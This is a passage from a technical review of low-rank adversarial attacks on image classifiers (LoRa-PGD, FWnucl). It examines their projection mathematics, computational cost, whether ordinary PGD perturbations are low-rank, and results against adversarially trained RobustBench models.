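This expression decreases until t reaches ‖A_r‖ and increases after that. The best t is therefore ‖A_r‖ if ‖A_r‖ ≤ ε, and ε otherwise, which is the rule stated above.

The same argument works for a colour image whose channels share one budget. The attacker truncates each channel separately and scales them all by the same factor. If the r-th and (r+1)-th singular values of a channel are equal, there may be several nearest rank-r matrices, and the attacker can use any of them.

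*Projecting onto the intersection of a cone and a sphere* (2017) proves a similar rule for convex cones, which are convex sets that contain every positive multiple of their members. If the projection of a point onto the cone is nonzero, rescaling it to a prescribed norm gives the nearest point of the cone with that norm. Matrices of rank at most r do not form a convex set, so this theorem does not cover them and the separate proof is necessary.

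The order of truncating and scaling matters. Let A have singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1, so that its norm is 5, and let ε = 1 and r = 1. Truncating first leaves a single singular value of 4, which scaling reduces to 1. Scaling first gives singular values of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and truncating then leaves only 0.8, with a fifth of the budget unused. An attacker who runs PGD to the end and then truncates also leaves part of the budget unused, because PGD has already scaled the perturbation to the budget. The truncated matrix is still the nearest allowed matrix to PGD's output, but scaling it back up to norm ε will usually give a higher loss, which is the attacker's goal.

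### The same projection under an ℓ∞ budget

The proof relies on the fact that the Frobenius norm depends only on the singular values. The ℓ∞ norm also depends on where the large entries lie. The usual way to enforce it is to clip each entry to the range from −ε to ε, which can change the rank. The matrix on the left below has rank one because its bottom row is twice its top row. Clipping it at 2 gives the middle matrix, which has rank two.

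```
original      clipped       scaled        closer
1   2         1   2         0.5  1        1.28  1.6
2   4         2   2         1    2        1.6   2
```

Scaling the whole matrix down preserves its rank but doesn't always give the nearest allowed matrix. Here, the scaled matrix is at a squared distance of 6.25 from the original. The matrix on the right also has rank one and no entry above 2, but its squared distance from the original is about 4.4.

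Truncation causes the opposite problem, because it can push an entry over the limit. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix with three entries of 1 and a 0 in the bottom right corner satisfies an ℓ∞ budget of 1, but the nearest rank-one matrix has about 1.17 in the top left corner. An attacker could alternate between clipping and truncating until both limits hold, but the result is not guaranteed to be the nearest matrix that satisfies both.

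A general formula that is quick to evaluate is very unlikely to exist. Let G be a matrix of whole numbers, set ε = 1, and let t = N × M. Suppose the attacker could find the rank-one matrix D nearest to tG among those with entries between −1 and 1. The squared distance is

t²‖G‖² − 2t⟨G, D⟩ + ‖D‖²,

and its last term is never more than t. Since the middle term carries a factor of 2t, the nearest D must have a value of ⟨G, D⟩ within 1/2 of the highest possible one. That highest value is the ∞→1 norm of G, which is a whole number, so rounding ⟨G, D⟩ up would reveal it exactly. Alon and Naor showed that computing this norm is NP-hard even for matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1, and the projection is therefore NP-hard as well.

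LoRa-PGD avoids the projection because it only rescales the perturbation. An attacker could change step 2 so that the largest entry of the perturbation equals ε, and the result would satisfy both limits. But one pixel would then determine the strength of the whole perturbation. If that pixel changes four times as much as a typical one, the typical pixel changes by only a quarter of the allowed amount.

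### Adding one rank-one pattern at a time

FWnucl searches a nuclear-norm ball with the Frank–Wolfe method, also known as the conditional gradient method. Instead of stepping along the gradient and projecting back, a Frank–Wolfe attack treats the loss as linear, finds the best point of the whole ball for that linear loss, and moves part of the way towards it. In a nuclear-norm ball of radius ρ, that point puts the whole budget on the gradient's strongest pattern. As Kazemi and colleagues set it out in 2020, the attack on one channel goes as follows:

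1. Start with no perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture, as a matrix.
3. Find its strongest rank-one pattern uvᵀ, where u and v are the singular vectors that belong to the largest singular value.
4. Choose a fraction γ between 0 and 1. Multiply the current perturbation by 1 − γ and add γρuvᵀ.
5. Return to step 2, or stop and clamp the picture.

Each round adds one rank-one matrix, so after T rounds the rank is at most T. The nuclear norm can't exceed ρ, because each new perturbation is a weighted average of two matrices whose nuclear norm is at most ρ. With γ = 1/2 in the first two rounds, for example, the perturbation has weight 0.25ρ on the first rank-one matrix and 0.5ρ on the second. If a later round has γ = 1, it removes all the earlier matrices and the rank drops back to one.

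Kazemi and colleagues choose γ by dividing the gain that the linear approximation predicts for a full step by L times the squared length of that step, then clipping the result to between 0 and 1. L is an estimate of how sharply the loss can curve, and is the only number the attacker has to tune. To escape poor local maxima, they suggest using random starts or updating a randomly chosen colour channel at each step.

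Step 3 needs only the leading pair of singular vectors, which the Lanczos algorithm finds without a full SVD by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors. Kazemi and colleagues contrast this with projected gradient descent on the same ball, which must compute all the singular values at each iteration and shrink them until their sum fits the budget.

FWnucl gives weaker control over the rank than LoRa-PGD. The attacker sets a nuclear-norm budget and a number of rounds. The rank of each channel cannot exceed the number of rounds, but this bound is useful only when that number is small compared with the size of the channel. Kazemi and colleagues ran 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, which allows a rank of up to 20 out of 32, and 100 on ImageNet, which allows up to 100 out of 224. If the channels share one nuclear-norm budget, each round changes only one of them, and the number of rounds limits the sum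 of the three ranks.

The group version confines the change to parts of the picture. The attacker divides the pixels into blocks, for instance by segmenting the picture into objects, and limits the sum of the nuclear norms of the change in each block. Each round adds a rank-one pattern inside a single block. Surrounding that pattern with zeros doesn't raise its rank, so the change in a whole channel still has rank at most equal to the number of rounds.

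Each block can also have a weight w, which gives it a budget of ρ/w, so a smaller weight permits a larger change. Kazemi and colleagues set the weights from the variance of the pixels in each block, since people notice changes less in a busy area than in a smooth one. In their ImageNet examples, the perturbations are concentrated around the object that determines the label.

Kazemi and colleagues' formula for choosing the block contains a slip. It selects the block whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), but a rank-one pattern can use only one of those values. Suppose the gradient has singular values 3, 3 and 3 in one block and 5 and 1 in another. The published rule selects the first block because its sum is 9 rather than 6, and the linear gain is 3ρ. The exact Frank–Wolfe step would select the second block and gain 5ρ. The published rule still keeps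 the perturbation within its budget, but the search may progress more slowly.

### What clamping does to the rank

All these attacks finish by clamping pixel values to the valid range, and clamping can raise the rank as clipping does. Suppose an attack darkens every pixel of a 32 by 32 channel by 0.02, which is a rank-one change. If the 32 pixels on the diagonal are already black, clamping cancels the change there and leaves it everywhere else. The remaining perturbation has rank 32. The norm budget still holds, but the stated rank of a LoRa-PGD perturbation describes it before clamping. The effect is greatest in pictures with large black or white areas. (Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file has a similar effect, because it rounds each value to one of 256 levels.)

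LoRa-PGD clamps pixel values to the valid range in every round, before it computes the loss. The gradient is zero for any pixel that the perturbation has pushed out of range, so that pixel no longer affects the update. FWnucl clamps only the final image, so it may use part of its budget on changes that clamping removes.

Step 3 of FWnucl would not work if the pixel range were enforced in every round, because the leading singular vectors would no longer give the best linear move. An attacker could in principle still find that move with semidefinite programming. *Concentration-Based Guarantees for Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction* (2011) notes that this method can handle a nuclear-norm constraint together with a linear objective and further linear constraints, and the pixel range amounts to two linear constraints per pixel. But the attacker would have to solve a new program for every round and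 every picture, each with about 100,000 such constraints for a 224 by 224 channel. The best move might also have a high rank, in which case the limit of one new pattern per round would no longer hold. Kazemi and colleagues concede that clamping only at the end gives up any guarantee of convergence, and they judge the attack by its success rate instead.

### Convex substitutes for the two limits

A Frank–Wolfe attack can use any convex set over which a linear function is easy to optimize. The smallest convex set containing all perturbations that satisfy both constraints is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those perturbations. For perturbations of rank at most one and Frobenius norm at most ε, the hull is the nuclear-norm ball of radius ε. FWnucl therefore searches the convex hull for a rank limit of one, but at higher ranks the nuclear norm is not the best choice.

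McDonald, Pontil and Stamos (2016), in *Fitting Spectral Decay with the k-Support Norm*, describe the right ball for a rank limit of r and a Frobenius budget. They call the corresponding norm the spectral k-support norm, where k is the rank limit, here r. Its square is

σ₁² + … + σ_ℓ² + (σ_{ℓ+1} + σ_{ℓ+2} + …)² / (r − ℓ).

Here ℓ is the largest number below r for which (r − ℓ)σ_ℓ is at least the sum of the later singular values, or zero if there is none. The formula combines the largest singular values as the Frobenius norm does and the rest as the nuclear norm does. For a matrix of rank at most r, it equals the Frobenius norm.

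A simpler substitute would limit the Frobenius norm to ε and the nuclear norm to √r · ε, since every perturbation that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies these. The resulting set is somewhat larger than the convex hull. With r = 2 and ε = 4.3, a perturbation with singular values 4, 1 and 1 satisfies both limits, because its Frobenius norm is 4.24 and its nuclear norm of 6 is below 6.08. But its spectral k-support norm is 4.47, which exceeds ε, so it lies outside the convex hull. *Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm* (2012) showed that, for vectors with few non-zero entries, the k-support norm likewise gives a strictly tighter limit than the two simpler norms together whenever k is above one.

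The point in this ball that maximizes a linear loss is the gradient truncated to rank r and rescaled to norm ε, which is also the best low-rank perturbation for that loss. McDonald and colleagues use this step in the Frank–Wolfe method to fill in missing matrix entries, and an attacker could use it too. Each round would add r patterns instead of one, so the rank could reach rT after T rounds, and the attacker would have to truncate the result to rank r at the end.

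For a rank limit with an ℓ∞ budget, the usual substitute is the max-norm. To compute it, write a matrix as a product UV, multiply the length of the longest row of U by the length of the longest column of V, and take the smallest result over all ways of writing the matrix. Cai and Zhou (2013), in *Matrix completion via max-norm constrained optimization*, give the bounds

ℓ∞ norm ≤ max-norm ≤ √rank × ℓ∞ norm.

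Any perturbation of rank at most r within an ℓ∞ budget of ε therefore has a max-norm of at most √r · ε. An attacker can search the convex set of perturbations that satisfy both the ℓ∞ and max-norm limits. In the earlier 4 by 4 examples, the max-norm is ε for the stripes and 2ε for the mixed-signs pattern. For r = 3, the max-norm limit is about 1.73ε. The mixed-signs pattern exceeds this limit at full strength but satisfies it when scaled to 86%, even though its rank is still four.

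For rank one, the exact convex hull is the set of weighted averages of the rank-one sign matrices multiplied by ε. A 32 by 32 channel has 2^63 of these sign matrices. Cai and Zhou note that the max-norm ball contains this hull and fits inside a copy of it enlarged by the Grothendieck constant, which is less than 1.79. The ball can also feasibly be searched with Frank–Wolfe methods, which *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) makes applicable by treating a matrix of limited max-norm as one block of a larger symmetric matrix with a limited diagonal.

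The definition of the max-norm also suggests a way to enforce an ℓ∞ budget in an attack that works with factors. If no row of U and no column of V is longer than √ε, no entry of UV can exceed ε. The attacker could shorten any row or column that grows too long, without weakening the whole perturbation because of one pixel. This excludes some allowed perturbations, because a rank-r matrix can satisfy the ℓ∞ budget with a max-norm of up to √r · ε.

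An attacker can also turn the limits into penalties. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) look for a single perturbation that hides objects from a detector in every frame of a video. They average the loss over the frames and subtract λ₁ times the nuclear norm and λ₂/2 times the squared Frobenius norm of each channel. Each step takes the SVD of a matrix that combines the current perturbation with recent gradients, and removes every pattern whose singular value is below λ₁. It then keeps at most the k largest remaining values, which limits the rank directly. The penalties favour small perturbations, but the attacker can't set the perturbation's size in advance, so the attack is harder to compare with others at an equal budget.

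None of these substitutes makes the attacker's problem convex, because the network's loss still has many local peaks.

### Time and memory

Savostianova and colleagues timed their attack on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. The figures below are in milliseconds per batch of 100 images, with the rank set to 10% of its maximum for the two low-rank attacks.

| Model | PGD | LoRa-PGD | PGD, then SVD |
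|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 275 | 287 | 378 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 326 | 335 | 438 |
| ImageNet, standard | 717 | 728 | 3,167 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 9,941 | 9,964 | 12,247 |

LoRa-PGD is slightly slower than PGD on every model because each step still runs a full-size image through the network and computes a full-size gradient, then does extra work on the factors. It saves time compared with truncating PGD's perturbation, which requires an SVD. The SVD adds about 0.1 seconds per batch on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 to 2.5 seconds on ImageNet, almost regardless of the model. On ImageNet, this more than quadruples the time for the standard model but adds only 23% for the much slower adversarially trained one. Truncating after each of the ten steps would add roughly ten times as much time.

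The comparison probably overstates how long truncation takes at low rank. The SVD baseline takes the same time at 10% of the maximum rank as at 50%, which suggests that it computes every singular value and then discards most of them. A method such as Lanczos could compute only the leading ones. The LoRa-PGD times also can't include the SVD that the warm-up start needs, because on the standard CIFAR-10 model LoRa-PGD takes only 11 milliseconds longer than PGD, while the baseline's SVD takes about 100. Using the warm-up start would add the time for that SVD.

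The memory figures for CIFAR-10 are 12,002 Kb for ordinary perturbations and the following for LoRa-PGD:

| Share of maximum rank | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Kb) | 2,254 | 4,504 | 7,504 | 9,754 | 12,002 |

These figures match ranks of 3, 6, 10, 13 and 16, with four bytes per stored number and 1,000 images, but Savostianova and colleagues report 5,000 images, which would need about 60,000 Kb for ordinary perturbations. The number of images doesn't affect the proportions.

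Savostianova and colleagues also say that the attack needs less memory while it runs. This is doubtful, because every iteration builds the full perturbed image and the full gradient before reducing anything to the size of the factors.

The comparison with LoRA is misleading here because making a perturbation low-rank saves little memory. Liu and colleagues explain that Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, so a layer of m by n weights takes up 3mn numbers. LoRA reduces this to 3(m + n)r, not counting the original weights, which stay in memory unchanged. PGD keeps no running averages, and a CIFAR-10 perturbation takes up only about 12 kilobytes, far less than the network itself.

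In her doctoral thesis, *Low-rank structures for robustness in Deep Learning*, Savostianova (2025) reports that adversarial training with the low-rank attack can make models more robust. The storage saving matters only to someone who reuses perturbations during training. Reusing them avoids computing new gradients, but they were made for an earlier version of the model and may no longer fool the current one.

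## Are ordinary adversarial perturbations already low-rank?

Savostianova and colleagues designed LoRa-PGD after comparing the singular values of images before and after ordinary PGD attacks and finding that many had barely changed. They inferred that PGD's perturbations are approximately low-rank, although nothing in the algorithm limits their rank. Liu and colleagues go further and call adversarial perturbations "intrinsically low-rank". If they are right, a rank limit should weaken an attack only slightly, because it mostly excludes perturbations that the attacker would not have used anyway.

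Both groups rely mainly on histograms of the relative change in the singular values. Savostianova and colleagues attacked 5,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on standard and adversarially trained models. Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The changes clustered even more tightly around zero on an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

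### The picture's singular values and the perturbation's

The rank of a perturbation depends on its own singular values, but the histograms record changes in the singular values of the picture. These can behave very differently, even in a picture of four pixels:

```
original     perturbation     result
7   6         0  −1           7   5
5   7         1   0           6   7
```

The result is the original flipped over its diagonal, which leaves the singular values at about 12.5 and 1.5, so every relative change is exactly zero. Yet the perturbation has two equal singular values, which is as far from low-rank as a 2 by 2 matrix can get. The opposite error is also possible, because adding 1 to the top left pixel alone is a rank-one change but raises the original's two singular values by about 4% and 31%.

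Perturbation theory explains why the histograms miss so much. As Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, sets out, a small perturbation δ changes the i-th singular value of a picture to approximately

σᵢ + uᵢᵀδvᵢ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the picture's own singular vectors. The added term measures how much δ overlaps with the picture's i-th pattern. A 32 by 32 channel has only 32 such patterns, while a perturbation of that channel has 1,024 independent components. To a first approximation, the singular values respond to 32 of those components and ignore the other 992.

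A small perturbation δ can also change an image's large singular values by only a small fraction, whatever the rank of δ. No singular value can change by more than the spectral norm of δ, which is at most the ℓ2 norm of δ. For example, if every pixel of a 224 by 224 channel is at half brightness, the largest singular value is 112, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 can change it by at most about 0.2%.

Random noise, which has full rank, could therefore produce a similar peak at zero. Noise with an ℓ2 norm of 0.25 in a 224 by 224 channel typically changes a singular value by only about 0.001, to first order. Even a singular value of 1, less than a hundredth of the largest, would change by about 0.1%. Neither Savostianova and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare their histograms with those for random noise of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the peak is specific to adversarial perturbations.

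Savostianova and colleagues also note that PGD mainly affects an image's smaller singular values. Under Kumar's formula, this holds for small perturbations in general, because the same absolute change is a larger fraction of a small singular value. Kumar used the effect to detect attacks by summing the squares of an image's smallest singular values and flagging unusual totals. With a false alarm rate of about 10%, the test detected every attacked MNIST image at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, and between 78% and 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

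Counting how many of a picture's zero singular values become non-zero would be a better test of rank than Kumar's, which uses the total size of the small values and so doesn't show how many of them changed. Adding a perturbation of rank r raises a picture's rank by at most r, so the count would give a lower bound on the perturbation's rank. MNIST digits suit this test because their black margins make many of their singular values zero.

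An attack can also work by changing the picture's singular vectors. In *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) replaced the singular values of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with those of the clean originals, but kept the attacked singular vectors. They tested networks trained with four kinds of adversarial training. Under PGD, the replacement raised robust accuracy only slightly, so most of the damage must have remained in the vectors. Accuracy rose much more under C&W and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

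This suggests another explanation for the tight peak that Liu and colleagues found for their adversarially trained model. The attack may have left the singular values unchanged because it altered mainly the singular vectors, which a perturbation of any rank could do.

### What the number of classes limits

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof. Its first part, on the smallest perturbation that fools a linear model, restricts the perturbation to a subspace but not its matrix rank. They extend the argument to attacks that take many steps. Let C be the number of classes, and let J be the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class that holds the gradient of that class's score with respect to every pixel. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at step t is

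J(x + δₜ)ᵀ vₜ,

where vₜ is a list of C numbers that describe how the loss responds to each score. Each gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the C rows of J, and it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 10 dimensions out of 3,072.

The proof is correct about each gradient, but this part also limits the dimension of the space the gradients span, not the rank of each perturbation as a matrix. For example, a classifier for 32 by 32 greyscale images might add up the pixels on the diagonal and compare the total with a threshold. Its gradient has the same value along the diagonal and is zero elsewhere. Every gradient step therefore lies in a one-dimensional space, but the best ℓ2 perturbation is a multiple of the identity matrix, with rank 32 and equal singular values.

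The bound is weak even as a statement about spans. Ten gradient steps from the clean image produce a sum of ten vectors, which lies in a space of at most ten dimensions. This is a tighter limit than the 1,000 dimensions allowed by ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The Jacobian also changes with the image, so the C-dimensional space can differ from one step to the next. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD follows the signs of the gradient, and the resulting sign vector generally lies outside the space that contains the gradient.

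Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) obtain a similar result in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. Their attack forces a model to put up to 30 chosen classes in a chosen order. It builds the perturbation from the right singular vectors of the Jacobian, each of which is a whole image. The attack outperformed the best earlier method for this task on ImageNet, so these directions are useful to an attacker. However, the construction does not limit the matrix rank of any of these images.

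*Subspace Defense* (2024), a study of language data, stacks the changes that attacks cause in a model's internal features into a matrix with one row for each text, and finds that its singular values fall quickly. As with the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, this shows only that attacks on different inputs share directions.

### Effective rank

A direct test has to start from the perturbation's own singular values. Counting the non-zero ones isn't very informative, because clamping and rounding can make a perturbation full-rank by adding tiny amounts. The effective rank is more useful:

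effective rank = (nuclear norm / Frobenius norm)² = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

If r singular values are equal and the others are zero, the effective rank is r. The effective rank never exceeds the true rank, because the nuclear norm of a rank-r matrix is at most √r times its Frobenius norm. Singular values of 4, 2, 2 and 1 give an effective rank of 81/25, or 3.24. Multiplying the perturbation by a nonzero constant doesn't change its effective rank.

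Kazemi and colleagues report the nuclear and ℓ2 norms of attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and the effective rank can be calculated from them. The two norms can't refer to the same matrix, however. A matrix's nuclear norm is never below its Frobenius norm, but for FWnucl with a nuclear-norm radius of 1 on ResNet-18, a common image network, the mean nuclear norm is 0.91 and the mean ℓ2 norm is 1.38. The ℓ2 norm evidently covers the whole image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, and FGSM, which does almost exactly this, has a reported mean of 1.73. The nuclear norms must therefore be per channel.

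If the three channels are equally strong, each has an ℓ2 norm of 1/√3 times the total, and the effective rank of a channel is

3 × (nuclear norm / ℓ2 norm)².

For the ResNet-18 network, this gives:

| Attack | Mean ℓ2 norm, whole picture | Mean nuclear norm, per channel | Effective rank, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 1.68 | 3.88 | 16.0 |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 1.73 | 4.04 | 16.4 |
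| FWnucl, radius 1 | 1.38 | 0.91 | 1.3 |
| FWnucl, radius 3 | 3.37 | 2.72 | 2.0 |

The figures are estimates because they come from averages over many images. If an image's channels are unequal, the formula gives a lower bound on their average effective rank, so the true figure for PGD may be somewhat above 16. On the two other networks, a wide ResNet and ResNet-50, the estimates for PGD are 16.8 and 16.5, and those for FWnucl are below 2.4.

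For comparison, a large square matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 72% of its maximum, or 23 for a 32 by 32 channel. PGD's ℓ∞ perturbations are thus more concentrated than noise, but far less concentrated than those of FWnucl, which favours low rank. It's hard to call PGD's perturbations low-rank by this measure.

However, the effective rank doesn't determine how much of a perturbation is concentrated in its strongest patterns. In a channel with an effective rank of 16, the three strongest patterns could hold as little as 19% of the squared norm, if 16 singular values are equal and the rest are zero. They could also hold about 79%, if the other 29 patterns share the remainder equally. This is possible because many weak patterns can raise the effective rank a lot while adding little to the size of the perturbation.

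### How much the strongest patterns hold

In *SRAP*, Cho, Ko and Kang (2026) measured the spectrum directly. They added perturbations to photographs of faces so that face-swapping software would fail to copy the person's identity. The attack is ordinary PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, aimed at networks that encode faces and pictures rather than at a classifier. For ten 512 by 512 pixel pictures, they computed the share of the perturbation's squared norm in its strongest patterns. The last column below gives approximate shares for a random matrix of the same size.

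| Patterns kept, out of 512 | Share of squared norm, PGD | Share, random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 20 | 58% | 14% |
| 50 | 83% | 31% |
| 100 | 94% | 53% |

A tenth of the patterns hold five-sixths of the squared norm, so these perturbations can reasonably be called approximately low-rank, though not exactly low-rank. The shares also imply an effective rank of at most about 178, which is 35% of the maximum, compared with 72% for noise and about 50% for PGD on CIFAR-10. Differences in image size and in the networks attacked could both contribute to the gap between the two PGD figures.

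Cho and colleagues compared the real perturbation with a shuffled copy, which keeps every pixel change but moves it to a random position. Beyond the leading singular values, the real perturbation's spectrum approached that of the shuffled copy. They also ran the attack from different random starts and measured how well the runs' leading patterns agreed, after correcting for chance. Agreement was highest for roughly the first 45 patterns, which suggests that much of the weaker remainder depends on the starting point.

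The weaker patterns also seem to matter little for the attack's purpose. When Cho and colleagues truncated the perturbation to a fixed rank after every PGD step, the disruption of the face's identity rose quickly with that rank and was close to its plateau at rank 50. The part discarded at rank 50 was mostly fine detail, with 93% of its squared norm at high spatial frequencies, although they point out that rank and frequency are different properties.

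Liu and colleagues report a related test on 1,000 images. Their C&W perturbations had a median ℓ2 norm of 2.27, which rose to 2.44 after they rebuilt the perturbations from the top 20% of singular values. They cite the closeness of the two figures as evidence that the perturbations are low-rank. But dropping singular values can't increase a perturbation's ℓ2 norm, so they must have also rescaled the truncated perturbations or run a further search, and they don't explain which.

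If each truncated perturbation was enlarged until it fooled the model again, the extra 7% in norm indicates how concentrated the original perturbations were. Assuming that the loss is linear and the original perturbation is a multiple of the gradient, the top fifth of the patterns held about 87% of the squared norm, compared with about 54% for a random matrix. If the search was instead repeated under the rank limit, the 7% measures how much more norm a low-rank attack needs, and the original perturbations could have been spread much more evenly across the patterns.

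### What would settle the question for ℓ2 attacks

The ℓ∞ measurements do not apply to the ℓ2 version of PGD that Savostianova and colleagues used. Taking the sign of a gradient can turn a low-rank matrix into a high-rank one, so an ℓ∞ perturbation may contain patterns that the gradient does not. An ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself without adding such patterns, so its perturbations could well be concentrated in fewer singular values.

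Savostianova and colleagues directly measured the average nuclear norm of PGD's ℓ2 perturbations. At a fixed ℓ2 norm, it was smaller for adversarially trained models than for standard ones. They describe PGD as producing stronger attacks on standard models from the perspective of singular values. But a smaller nuclear norm at the same ℓ2 norm means a lower effective rank, so the attacks on adversarially trained models concentrate on fewer patterns. This is better evidence than the histograms, but it only compares the models and doesn't establish that any of the perturbations are low-rank.

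Savostianova and colleagues plot nuclear norms, which could partly answer this question if converted to effective ranks, but they do not make the conversion. Because they average the nuclear norm over the channels and use a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the effective rank is about 12 times the square of the nuclear norm. An average nuclear norm of 0.5 would mean an effective rank of 3, while 1.15 would mean 16 and 1.39 would mean 23, the figure for noise.

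The truncation baseline gives indirect evidence that PGD's perturbations on the standard CIFAR-10 model are not almost entirely rank three. Truncating them to that rank, a tenth of the maximum, gave essentially the same scores as LoRa-PGD and left about four times as many predictions unchanged as PGD did. If the original perturbations had been almost entirely rank three, truncation would have removed almost nothing, and the score should have stayed close to PGD's. The attack's success on some pictures therefore depended on the discarded patterns or on the part of the norm budget lost with them.

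Measuring this directly would take little extra computation, because the baseline already computes the SVD. Before clamping adds further patterns, a researcher would record the share of each ℓ2 perturbation's squared norm held by the r strongest patterns of each channel, for every r. Repeating the calculation on a copy with shuffled pixels would supply the missing comparison with noise. To find out whether the weak patterns affect the model, the researcher could truncate each perturbation, scale it back to its original norm, and count how many still cause an error. Both standard and adversarially trained models would need testing, since their nuclear norms differ.

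A low-rank attack could work well even if ordinary perturbations are not low-rank. Suppose three equal patterns hold 80% of the squared norm of a 32 by 32 gradient, and the other 29 share the rest equally. The gradient's effective rank is about 16, but under an ℓ2 budget a rank-three attack still gets 89% of the unrestricted linear gain.

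## Do low-rank attacks work on adversarially trained models at an equal pixel norm?

Low-rank attacks work on adversarially trained models, but not as well as ordinary PGD. The main evidence comes from Savostianova and colleagues, who ran PGD and LoRa-PGD at the same ℓ2 norm on eight adversarially trained models and two standard ones. PGD changed more predictions on every adversarially trained model, but the gap narrowed as the rank limit rose.

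The experiments used 5,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with budgets of 0.5 and 0.25. Each attack ran once, for ten gradient steps. LoRa-PGD's rank limit ranged from 10% to 50% of the maximum, which is about 3 to 16 for a CIFAR-10 channel and about 22 to 112 for an ImageNet channel. The experiments covered all three starting points at each rank.

The table below gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The LoRa-PGD figures use the warm-up start, a truncated FGSM perturbation of the model under attack, which was usually the strongest start on the robust models. Each robust model is named by the first author and year of its paper. Liu 2023 is not the 2026 paper by Liu, Shi and colleagues. The last two columns give the number of predictions that LoRa-PGD changed divided by the number that PGD changed.

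| Model | LoRa-PGD, 10% rank | 30% rank | 50% rank | PGD | Share of PGD's changes, 10% rank | Share, 50% rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 95% | 101% |
| Wang 2023 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 78% | 95% |
| Rebuffi 2021 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 84% | 96% |
| Augustin 2020 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 83% | 98% |
| Rice 2020 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 84% | 96% |
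| ImageNet, standard | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99% | 100% |
| Wong 2020 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 94% | 97% |
| Liu 2023 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 95% | 97% |
| Engstrom 2019 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 42.5 | 94% | 96% |
| Salman 2020 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 93% | 96% |

The low-rank attack closes most of its gap with PGD at low ranks. On Rice 2020, PGD's lead falls from 4.9 percentage points at 10% of the maximum rank to 2.6 at 20% and 1.5 at 30%, then barely changes, ending at 1.3.

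Half the maximum rank is a mild restriction, since it leaves the attacker three quarters of the free parameters. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from LoRa-PGD's search over factors rather than from the rank limit. Running LoRa-PGD at full rank would remove the rank limit and show how much the search contributes, but Savostianova and colleagues stop at 50%. However, truncated PGD scores essentially the same as LoRa-PGD, which suggests that the rank limit accounts for a good part of the gap, even if truncation also wastes some of the norm budget.

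The smallest lead, on Augustin 2020 at half the maximum rank, is 0.3 points, or 15 pictures. Whether this is more than chance depends on how many pictures only one of the two attacks succeeded on, which Savostianova and colleagues don't report. If there were only 15, PGD succeeded on all of them. If there were 205, PGD succeeded on 110 and the low-rank attack on 95, which could easily be chance. But PGD leads in all 120 comparisons on the robust models (eight models, five ranks and three starts). These comparisons are far from independent because they share pictures and models, but chance doesn't plausibly explain the whole pattern.

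The models' order of robustness is also the same under every attack. From most to least robust, it is Wang, Augustin, Rebuffi and Rice on CIFAR-10, and Liu, Engstrom, Salman and Wong on ImageNet. A model whose training method left it particularly weak to low-rank perturbations should have dropped in this order when the rank limit was tight, but no model did.

### What the models had learned to resist

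All ten models come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public collection that lists each model's accuracy on clean pictures and under attack. The attack is usually AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. *RobustBench* groups the models by the norm and budget of the test.

| Model | Norm and budget in RobustBench | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
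|---|---|---|---|
| Wang 2023 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.2 | 83.7 |
| Rebuffi 2021 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8 | 78.8 |
| Augustin 2020 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.0 | 78.8 |
| Rice 2020 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.7 | 67.7 |
| Wong 2020 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 55.6 | 26.2 |
| Liu 2023 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.0 to 78.9 | 55.8 to 59.6 |
| Engstrom 2019 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| Salman 2020 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 52.9 to 68.5 | 25.3 to 38.1 |

Several of these papers released more than one model, and Savostianova and colleagues don't specify which ones they attacked. Their timings suggest that they used the smaller of Wang's two networks. For Rebuffi and Augustin, the table uses the version whose accuracy under attack best fits the PGD score. For Liu and Salman, it gives the range across versions.

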